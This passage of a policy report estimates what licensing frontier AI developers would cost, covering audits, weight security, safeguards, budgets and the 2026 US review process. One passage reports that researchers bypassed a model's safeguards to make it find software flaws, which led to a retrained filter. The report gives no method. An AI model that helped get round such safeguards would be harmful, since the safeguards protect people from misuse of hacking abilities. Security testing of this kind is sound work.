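Rinehart instead asked three language models to act as a company's compliance officer and estimate the hours needed in the first year. The estimates were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. Rinehart concludes that official estimates may be too optimistic, and the models' figures were higher than the government's for most of the rules he tried.

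These answers are weak evidence. The highest is four times the lowest, and ChatGPT's is below the official figure. No company had yet complied with the proposed rule, so Rinehart had no real costs to check them against. The models may also have repeated assumptions from published complaints about regulation. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" and treats the models' answers as a rough check.

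Official estimates can be wrong in either direction. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Of the 200 paperwork estimates it reviewed, one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

Even at the higher figures, reporting would be a small part of the cost of a licence. Rinehart discusses a California study that uses a wage of about $101 an hour for lawyers. At that rate, 333 hours would cost $34,000 and 1,140 hours would cost $115,000. Wan's lower figure would pay for about 5,700 hours, or nearly three full-time staff for a year.

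Small companies may pay more per hour of compliance work. The California study assumed that a company's own staff would do the work at an average of $56 an hour. Rinehart notes that many small businesses would have to hire outside specialists, and cybersecurity consultants charge about $148 an hour.

Regular reports are a fixed cost, because a company files four a year whatever the size of its model, but the number of incident reports rises as the model is used more.

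### What would outside evaluators charge?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful recent prices. It describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each giving more confidence in the auditor's conclusions than the one below. The audits it prices cover both model testing and checks of company procedures, so the prices include external evaluation.

| Level | What the auditors do | Estimated price |
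|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test one system for a few weeks or months, relying heavily on what the company tells them | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Spend months repeating some of the company's own tests, reading internal documents and interviewing staff | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Monitor the company for several years, with authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year |
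| AAL-4 | Also inspect hardware and sites, to detect deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues say these estimates are loose and very uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that test AI models, so they know what testing involves, but they also want audits to become common. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded a non-profit called AVERI to promote audits.

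Brundage and colleagues' prices are much higher than The Future Society's. The Future Society's one-month evaluation implies about $62,000 in outside fees, so an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly five to ten times as much. The Future Society expected evaluations to become routine in a mature market, and it took its flat fee from safety checks on products such as cars, electrical equipment and medical devices. Brundage and colleagues also think automation could reduce prices, but they expect auditors to spend some of the savings on more thorough testing.

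The price of an audit depends on how long the auditors stay and how much they examine. A larger company may have more systems and staff to check, but the cost would not rise in proportion to the compute used for a model.

A government could not simply require the highest level. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was possible. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year and AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027, if companies and funders invested enough. They also say an AAL-3 auditor should not take payment from the company it audits. The developer might instead fund the audit through a levy, which the government could base on ability to pay.

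### Would developers pay for the regulator too?

Legislative staff often estimate what a bill would cost the government, which may be very different from what it would cost companies. For California's SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations reported in *SB 53* (2025) that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on outside consultants and eight staff to review incident reports, investigate and enforce the law. The estimate was for a version of the bill that also required independent audits from 2030.

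The text of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate requires large frontier developers to pay pro rata shares of the cost of running the scheme. Whether this fee is a fixed cost depends on how the bill is divided. If New York's regulator also spent $2 million a year and ten developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $200,000. If they paid in proportion to revenue, a developer with 1% of the industry's sales would pay $20,000.

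A licensing agency would probably need more than eight people, because it would have to approve each application as well as read reports. With 80 staff at the same cost per person, it would spend $20 million a year, or $2 million for each of ten licence holders.

### Protecting the weights

Security is likely to be the largest cost of a strict licence, and it is the hardest to estimate. RAND's security levels describe which attackers a developer should be able to stop, so two companies could reach the same level at very different costs. A company with one office and rented chips has less to defend than one with thousands of staff and its own data centres.

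The number of staff needed gives a rough estimate of the cost. AVERI was seeking $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). That is about $460,000 per person per year, including the organisation's other running costs. Experienced security engineers at an AI company could easily cost more.

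Suppose that reaching SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs or a hostile insider, takes ten extra people. They would control who can copy the weights, watch for suspicious access, test the defences and respond to break-ins. At $460,000 each, they would cost $4.6 million a year.

SL4 deals with attacks by states and would take many more staff. Keeping one person on duty 168 hours a week takes about five full-time staff, allowing for holidays and illness. Three such posts would need 15 people, and designing secure systems and checking suppliers would need more. If SL4 took 50 extra staff, they would cost $23 million a year, though the true figure could be half or twice that.

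Software may eventually do much of this work more cheaply. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests that AI agents could take over many cybersecurity tasks, although they could not physically guard a data centre. A developer that rents computing power already pays for some physical security through the rent.

Most of the staff cost is fixed, but the cost of secure hardware rises with the number of chips. If secure hardware added 5% to the price of compute, a developer with a $50 million compute bill would pay an extra $2.5 million and one with a $1 billion bill would pay an extra $50 million. This would be expensive for both but would not put the smaller developer at a disadvantage.

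For an open-weight developer, almost the whole security bill is an extra cost of getting a licence. A developer that plans to publish its weights has much less reason to protect them than a company that sells access to a secret model, which would pay for some of the security even without a licence. Security would still prevent theft before release and give the open-weight developer time to find dangerous capabilities, but the benefit would end once anyone could download the model.

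### Safeguards on the deployed model

A developer may also have to stop people from misusing the model after release. A common method is to run a second, smaller model that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse, such as an attempt to make a weapon. Staff have to build this filter, test it against people trying to get around it and deal with users it blocks by mistake, and these costs are mostly fixed.

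Running the filter takes computing power every time somebody uses the model, so this cost grows with the number of customers. If it added 2% to running costs, a developer that spent $20 million a year answering queries would pay an extra $400,000, and one that spent $2 billion would pay an extra $40 million. Many developers would use a filter anyway to avoid scandals and lawsuits, so only the stricter filtering required by the licence counts as an extra cost.

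### A light, a middle and a demanding licence

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety protocol, issue a transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents within 15 days. It does not set standards for the protocol (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The light licence in this report adds a short round of internal testing and an AAL-1 audit to these duties.

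SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, was much stricter. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it from unauthorised access, be able to shut it down completely and write a protocol that named specific safety tests. The developer would also have had to report incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing the model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047* (2024), called the requirements "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in compute. The demanding licence in this report goes further, requiring SL4 security and AAL-3 audits, while the middle licence requires SL3 and AAL-2.

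The table gives annual costs for a developer that trains one model above the threshold each year and spends $20 million a year running it for customers. Each staff member costs $460,000. Staff numbers and the running costs of the safeguards are assumptions.

| Annual cost, $ million | Light | Middle | Demanding | Fixed or growing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and legal staff (1, 3 or 8 people) | 0.46 | 1.38 | 3.68 | Fixed |
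| Internal evaluations (5 people for three months, 5 all year or 12 all year) | 0.58 | 2.30 | 5.52 | Mostly fixed per model |
| External evaluation and audit (AAL-1, AAL-2 or AAL-3) | 0.45 | 1.00 | 4.00 | Mostly fixed |
| Documentation and quality management | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.39 | Fixed |
| Regular and incident reports | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.57 | Mostly fixed |
| Regulator's fee, shared equally by ten developers | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.00 | Fixed if shares are equal |
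| Weight security (0, 10 or 50 people) | 0 | 4.60 | 23.00 | Mostly fixed |
| Building safeguards (0, 3 or 8 people) | 0 | 1.38 | 3.68 | Fixed |
| Running safeguards (0%, 2% or 5% of running costs) | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | Grows with use |
| **Total** | **1.75** | **12.56** | **43.84** | |

The light licence costs about twice as much as The Future Society's estimate for a 10²⁴ FLOP model, mainly because the audit is more expensive and the developer has to hire someone to run the process. The middle licence costs about $13 million, close to the $10 million licence in the earlier Cournot example.

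Security accounts for 43% of the difference in cost between the light and middle licences, and internal evaluations and safeguards account for most of the rest. Security also accounts for 59% of the difference between the middle and demanding licences. Documents and reports make up only about 4% of the total cost of the middle licence and 2% of the demanding one, so simplifying the forms would save smaller developers little.

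Nearly all of the cost is fixed. If the developer had ten times as many customers and spent $200 million a year running its model, the middle licence would cost $16 million, an increase of 29%. Training a second covered model each year would add perhaps $1 million for another three-month round of internal tests and an outside evaluation like the one at AAL-1.

The cost would not fall much after the first year, because an AI developer would have to test each new model and keep its security staff for as long as it had weights to protect. Its paperwork would cost less, since it could reuse earlier documents. In the California study, economists expected later privacy assessments to cost 15% to 30% as much as the first for the same reason.

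The cost estimates depend most on the security assumptions. The middle licence would cost $10 million if SL3 took five people instead of ten, and $17 million if it took 20. The demanding licence would cost $32 million if SL4 took 25 people instead of 50, and $67 million if it took 100, not counting any special hardware.

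## How large is that cost beside training budgets?

The demanding licence would cost Anthropic or OpenAI about 0.1% of what each spends on compute in a year. It would add about 19% to the compute cost of a single 10²⁶ FLOP training run, and would cost three times as much as training a large university model. Most developers training models at the university scale would not need a licence unless the government set the threshold very low.

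### What frontier developers spend

Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, and reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

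Anthropic's share prospectus shows third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Roughly 100 minutes of that revenue would cover the annual cost of the middle licence.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the share that served customers at less than a third. Since most of the spending went to research and development, research compute must have cost at least about $4.5 billion in six months, or about $9 billion a year.

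The cost of a single run is harder to establish. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data, in which the most expensive run up to July 2026 is estimated to have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That is about ten times the cost of GPT-4, or roughly a doubling every year since 2023. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown much faster, by about five times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Cheaper chips explain part of the difference, but the cost estimates may also miss the largest recent runs. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek was at the time the only developer of the new reasoning models that had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute.

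### Renting the chips or buying them

Estimates for the same training run can be $140 million or $1.9 billion, depending on how an analyst accounts for the chips. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate costs at rental prices, which suits smaller developers because most of them rent their chips.

Their method starts from a chip that can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. Training typically achieves between 15% and 35% of that speed. At 25%, one chip performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 112 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, near the middle of their price range, the run costs $225 million. Across their full ranges for speed and price, the cost varies from $120 million to $560 million.

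A developer that bought the chips would need about 47,000 of them to finish the run in 100 days. Suppose each costs $40,000, including its share of the servers and network, and lasts four years. The capital cost, which the developer would have to pay before starting, would be $1.9 billion. But the run uses only 100 days of the chips' four-year life, so its share of the purchase price is about $130 million. Electricity might add $10 million, making the amortised cost about $140 million. The chart of the most expensive runs uses the same kind of measure.

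The middle licence costs about $13 million a year, or 0.7% of the capital cost, 5.6% of the rental cost and 9% of the amortised cost. The Future Society estimated only 0.07% for a model of this size, partly because it compared compliance costs with nearly €2 billion of investment.

Rental prices also vary with contract length. Compute under short-term commitments costs "significantly more" than compute under multi-year ones, according to Anthropic's prospectus, and the company spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A start-up that needs chips for only a few months may have no cheaper option.

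### Why the final run is only part of the cost

Before the final training run, a developer pays for smaller-scale experiments, computer-generated training data and models it never releases. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6% of that compute went to the final runs of released models. They estimate the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

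For MiniMax, the middle licence would cost 39% as much as the final training runs but only 9% as much as all its research compute, so a critic and a supporter of licensing could quote very different percentages. Total research compute is the better comparison for a company deciding whether to stay in the business, because the company can't produce the final model without the earlier work.

Developers can also make a model look cheap by reporting only the cost of its last stage. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) objects that this left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model used to teach V3. The middle licence would cost more than twice the reported figure, but that figure would not have covered building V3 from scratch.

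### The three licences beside real budgets

The table compares the licence totals with the budgets of five organisations and the rental cost of two hypothetical runs. Z.ai and MiniMax represent mid-sized open-weight developers because both have published the weights of major models. Their figures cover the twelve months to June and September 2025 respectively, so their budgets may have grown since.

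Thinking Machines Lab is the example of a well-funded entrant. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it, and it raised about $2 billion in July 2025, before releasing a product. The assumption in the table is that it spends the money over two years.

The university model is Apertus, which two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. At the rental price above, that costs about $14 million.

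| Developer or run | Budget | Light licence ($1.75m) | Middle licence ($12.56m) | Demanding licence ($43.84m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all compute, at the rate of late 2026 | $40 billion a year | 0.004% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI, research compute, 2024 | $5 billion a year | 0.04% | 0.25% | 0.9% |
| Thinking Machines Lab, funding spread over two years | $1 billion a year | 0.2% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
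| One run of 10²⁶ FLOP, rented | $225 million | 0.8% | 5.6% | 19% |
| Z.ai, research compute, 2024–25 | $216 million a year | 0.8% | 5.8% | 20% |
| MiniMax, research compute, 2024–25 | $141 million a year | 1.2% | 8.9% | 31% |
| One run of 10²⁵ FLOP, rented | $22.5 million | 7.8% | 56% | 195% |
| Apertus, largest run, at rental prices | $14 million | 13% | 90% | 313% |

The middle licence would cost $12.56 million, or 8.9% of MiniMax's $141 million research compute bill. MiniMax also pays staff and serves customers, and if those costs together equalled its research compute bill, the licence would take about 4.5% of its whole budget.

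The licence totals assume a developer that spends $20 million a year running its model, but Anthropic spends far more. At its rate in the first half of 2026, it spent up to $6 billion a year on compute to serve customers. If filtering cost 2% of that, and Anthropic did none already, it would add at most $120 million a year. But a rival would also pay 2% of its own serving costs, so this part of the bill would give neither company an advantage.

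Frontier developers also do much of the required work already. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). If that week was typical, Anthropic spends more than $500 million a year on compute for safety work, about 12 times the cost of the demanding licence. The figure is uncertain because Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. If MiniMax spent 6% of its research compute on safety work, that would come to $8.5 million, less than the middle licence would cost.

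### Who would actually need the licence?

The cost of all three licences is negligible for Anthropic and OpenAI. The demanding licence would take 4.4% of Thinking Machines Lab's budget, which is noticeable but unlikely to make it give up. A company the size of MiniMax could probably absorb the cost of the middle licence, but the demanding one would take 31% of its research compute budget and force it to cut other work heavily.

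Under a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, however, neither MiniMax nor Z.ai would have needed a licence for the models in Denain and Wu's study. Assuming $2 per chip-hour, the final training runs of all the MiniMax models in the study used about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP combined, and those of the Z.ai models about 1.2 × 10²⁵. Even if each company had spent its whole research budget on one run, it would have fallen just short of the threshold. Under a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, their largest models might have needed a licence.

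The middle or demanding licence could have stopped Apertus. The universities trained it on a public supercomputer, so they didn't have to spend $14 million renting chips, but they would have had to pay for the licence in cash. Apertus was below both thresholds, so it would have needed a licence only if the government had set a lower limit, such as 10²⁴ FLOP.

Most university projects are far smaller. In 2023 a Stanford group adapted one of Meta's models to make Alpaca for less than $600, and even the light licence costs nearly 3,000 times as much. Such a project would need a licence only if the law counted the compute that Meta had used. Casper and colleagues would leave out open resources that a developer gets free, partly because it is often impossible to find out what went into them. They would include failed experiments and any teacher models used to train the final one, which would put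 more mid-sized developers over a given threshold.

The licence cost is therefore largest, relative to the training budget, for a developer just above the licensing threshold. If the training run were the only other cost of entry, adding one year of the middle licence would lower N + 1 in the Cournot formula by less than 3% for a 10²⁶ FLOP run and by about 20% for a 10²⁵ FLOP run. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. These would mostly cover developers with budgets near the top of the table.

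A much lower threshold could also cover many developers that the government does not know about. Epoch AI's projections of how many models will exceed each threshold include only notable, publicly announced models. For a threshold such as 10²³ FLOP, it says the total number of published models could easily be four times the projected number.

### Frontier budgets rise while old capabilities get cheaper

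If Anthropic's compute spending quadrupled again, the cost of the middle licence would fall from 0.03% of that spending to less than 0.01%. For a later entrant, the licence could become a larger share of compute spending over the same period, because a capability costs less to reproduce once another developer has achieved it.

Cheaper chips lower the price of each operation but not the number of operations in a run, so the developer would still need the licence. If the price halved, a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost about $112 million, and the middle licence would rise from 5.6% of the run's cost to 11%.

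Better training methods have a different effect because they reduce the number of operations. If a later developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with a tenth of the compute, its run would cost $22.5 million at current prices, and it would not need a licence under a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A regulator might judge the model just as dangerous as the original and lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. A middle licence would then cost the later developer the equivalent of 56% of its computing bill, compared with 5.6% for its predecessor.

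Including research could widen the gap further. If a pioneer's $225 million final run took 10% of its research compute, it would spend $2.25 billion to produce the model. An imitator that knew what worked might skip many of the experiments. If it skipped all of them, the middle licence would be 0.6% of the pioneer's budget and 5.6% of the imitator's, even for runs of the same size. A fixed cost would therefore take the largest share of the budgets of the companies most likely to undercut the leaders' prices.

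The amount that later developers save is uncertain. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to devote more of their research compute to final runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the expectation holds generally. The licence could also become cheaper if AI agents did more of the testing and security work.

### Chips, capital, talent and data

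A new developer already needs an enormous amount of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million equivalent chips at the end of 2025, and the 47,000 chips in the example above are less than 3% of that. Rijo reports that Anthropic has commitments of about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, including about $121 billion to Google's cloud business. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) argues that even the record spending of nearly $700 billion it expected from the largest cloud companies in 2026 would not buy enough compute to meet demand.

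Epoch AI also finds that most AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI, so an entrant can still bid for chips, though it may have to pay more than an incumbent with a long contract. A 10% premium on a $225 million training run would add $22.5 million, nearly twice the cost of the middle licence.

Companies that already have customers can raise capital most easily. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, according to Nolan. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That conclusion doesn't extend to a start-up with no revenue. The $2 billion that Thinking Machines Lab raised would pay for about 18 days of Anthropic's compute. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs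 about $38 billion to build, so a new company would almost certainly rent computing capacity.

Competing for experienced researchers is also expensive. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive accused him of exaggerating how common such offers were. One bonus of that size would pay for the middle licence for eight years.

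Licensing would worsen the staff shortage. The middle licence requires about 21 people for safety, testing, security and safeguards, and the demanding one requires 78. Frontier companies may already have people in most of these roles, but a start-up with 100 staff would have to compete with those companies to fill them.

Later developers can spend less on data than the first ones did, because they can train their models on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If frontier developers got better at blocking distillation, a new company would have to spend more on producing or buying training data.

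High training costs make the licence a smaller share of an entrant's budget, but they also mean fewer companies can enter. If only three start-ups could afford a 10²⁶ FLOP run and the licence kept one of them out, the market would lose a third of its potential entrants.

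## Could delay, secrecy and official discretion matter more than the bill?

A 30-day wait for approval could cost a small developer more than a full year of the light licence. Compliance budgets leave out this loss, the cost of not knowing what standard officials will apply, and the advantage of a company that can ask them. All three became practical problems in the United States in 2026, when the government began reviewing new models without a licensing law.

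### What a month costs

Suppose a developer spends $5 million a month and must wait 30 days for approval of a finished model. If its staff and chips can do nothing else useful in that time, the wait costs $5 million, which is nearly three times the annual cost of the light licence and 40% of the cost of the middle one. If half of them can start on the next model, the loss is about half as large.

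Waiting can cost a developer more if its model will be ahead of rivals for only a short time. Suppose the model would bring in $8 million a month for six months, until a rival matched it. If the developer has to wait a month and the rival does not, the model has only five months of sales, and revenue falls by a sixth, from $48 million to $40 million. The developer still spends $30 million over the six months, so its surplus falls by 44%, from $18 million to $10 million. This $8 million loss replaces the $5 million in the first example, because adding them would count the same month twice.

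If every developer waits 30 days for review, a six-month lead still lasts six months but starts 30 days later. A review shortens a developer's lead only when some rivals avoid the review or get through it faster.

Requiring a licence before training could cause a bigger loss, because the developer may already have reserved its chips. The 10²⁶ FLOP run in the previous section needed about 47,000 chips at $2 an hour each. Leaving them idle for 30 days would cost $68 million, more than five times the annual cost of the middle licence. The developer could wait for approval before booking, but then it would have to take whatever chips were available at the short-term price.

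The cost of delay rises with the size of the training run. A run a tenth of the size would leave a tenth as many chips idle, at a cost of $6.8 million. An equal wait is therefore a proportionally similar cost for large and small developers, unlike a fixed audit fee.

Delay may still hurt small developers more. A large company can keep selling its older models while the new one waits, but a start-up may have nothing else to sell. A start-up that has $30 million and spends $5 million a month would spend a sixth of its money during a 30-day wait, whereas Anthropic's cash and credit would easily cover one. Small developers may also wait longer. The FDA approved large companies' drugs faster, partly because it knew those companies better.

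### When nobody knows how long or how strict

An unpredictable wait is more dangerous to a start-up than a fixed one of the same average length. Suppose five reviews in six take 15 days and the sixth takes 105, for an average of 30. A developer with $15 million that spends $5 million a month can survive about 90 days without revenue. It would survive a fixed 30-day wait, but the unpredictable wait would give it a one-in-six chance of running out of money. A company with large reserves would only have to worry about the average wait.

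Uncertainty about the standard also makes preparation more expensive. The demanding licence costs about $31 million a year more than the middle one. A developer that did not know which standard officials would apply could prepare for the demanding licence and perhaps waste the extra money, or prepare for the middle one and risk refusal.

### The June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the White House began work on a system for reviewing such models. A draft order in May gave the government up to 90 days of access before a developer shared a model with other outside partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). President Trump rejected the draft, then on 2 June signed a version with a 30-day limit.

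The signed text of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who may use it before the public. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models.

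The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. If the partners then had exclusive access for two weeks, the public would wait 44 days in total, nearly a quarter of a six-month lead.

The order also sets no deadline for the government to tell a developer whether its model is covered. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds in its WSGR Data Advisor that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" and provides for sharing test results only "as appropriate". Developers therefore can do little to challenge a decision.

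### What happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June: Fable 5, with strong safeguards for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. Three days later the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

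The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic says weaker models could find the same flaws. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, about 19 days after the suspension. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, confirms the main events and reports that the government had let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos a few days earlier.

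The White House next asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, the first such request to an American AI company before a release (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). About 20 companies got access on 26 June. OpenAI had been previewing the model to officials for a month, and its chief executive had discussed it at the White House (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the first companies got access (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

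Accounts differ on whether OpenAI needed permission. A source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had given the company a "green light" after further testing. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

During the testing, OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer officials' questions. Anthropic has since promised to assign staff to work with government testers and to provide significant compute for government research. At the $460,000 per person used earlier, keeping two people in Washington would cost $920,000 a year, more than half the cost of the light licence. This is a fixed cost, and a start-up that paid it might still struggle to get a meeting with officials.

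The restrictions also affected start-ups that build products on other companies' models. The government's list of approved GPT-5.6 users was not public, and nobody could apply to join it, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. A start-up not on the list had to wait 13 days, while a competitor on it could start work immediately.

The developers that lost sales were Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest. Every day that Fable 5 was unavailable gave its rivals time to catch up. OpenAI said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default. In these two cases, official discretion hurt incumbents directly and smaller developers only indirectly, if at all.

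Developers cause some delays themselves. OpenAI slowed the release of its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, to add safety testing after finding that the model's hacking abilities could reach the company's own "critical" level. The model came out in stages from 3 September, starting with selected organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If a regulator can test a model while its developer is still testing it, the review may add little delay. However, officials have reportedly asked companies to submit models that are as close to release as possible, which leaves less time for the two sets of tests to overlap.

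### A framework that most developers cannot read

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline and went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August, but did not publish the text. People briefed on the meetings told Axios for another *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models and will probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems. During the review, a developer would have to limit its own employees' access to the model.

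More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy strengthens the biggest companies while everyone else has to work without knowing the rules, as Stan (2026) reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. The government had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions.

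The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covers or who had seen it. There was no sign of its release by early December.

The government has a good reason to hide the test questions, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. That reason does not apply to the timetable, the definition of a covered model or the way to request a review. Without that information, a well-funded entrant cannot tell investors whether its first model will need a review. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that companies outside the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to take part.

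Open-weight developers could gain or lose from their exclusion. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports one view that fewer obstacles will help them catch up and another that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The second effect depends on whether buyers care more about the review than homeowners seemed to care about tradespeople's licences.

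### Is it a licence in practice?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that several steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. It says the export controls on Anthropic showed other developers what could happen if they refused a request. It also warns that a president could use secret reviews to favour one company over another. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime".

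Legally, a developer can still release a model without joining the review. But the order does not limit the government's separate power to impose export controls, and Wilson Sonsini considers covered models strong candidates for them. A company that expects to lose its foreign customers if it refuses the review has little choice. However, the evidence for this pressure comes from only two developers, and OpenAI has said it cooperated because it thought this was the best route to a wide release.

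A licensing statute could reduce official discretion by publishing the standard, setting a deadline for decisions, requiring officials to give reasons and letting applicants appeal. These rules would help a start-up more than a company whose chief executive can get a meeting at the White House, but they would not reduce the cost of testing or security.

Instead, the administration has added another voluntary agreement. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment to internal controls and independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the agreement had no announced means of enforcement and that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

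### Do large companies want to be licensed?

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2023 that only a handful of companies could build the best models under a licensing system. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they say companies' lobbying for licences can be seen as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself. They warn that if the lobbying succeeded, the companies could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

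They also argue that licensing would be nearly impossible to enforce, because training keeps getting cheaper. They estimated that Falcon, one of the most capable open models at the time, cost less than $1 million to train. Licensing could be this hard to enforce and still shut out competitors, as they claim, because law-abiding companies would stay out of the market while malicious developers ignored the law.

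In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen similarly warned that some executives who called for regulation would profit from a cartel of government-approved suppliers. The firm he co-founded, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups, so it too has money at stake.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, called the June order a mistake that lays the groundwork for licensing. He objected especially to its classified threshold. Most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so researchers might not know whether the model they were training was covered. He could not tell whether the government had acted against Fable 5 to punish Anthropic or out of extreme caution about national security. An incumbent with enemies in government could therefore be at greater risk from a discretionary licence than an unknown start-up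 would be.

Supporters of licensing reply that the largest companies have often fought binding rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Anthropic first asked for changes, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models, but told senators two years later that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

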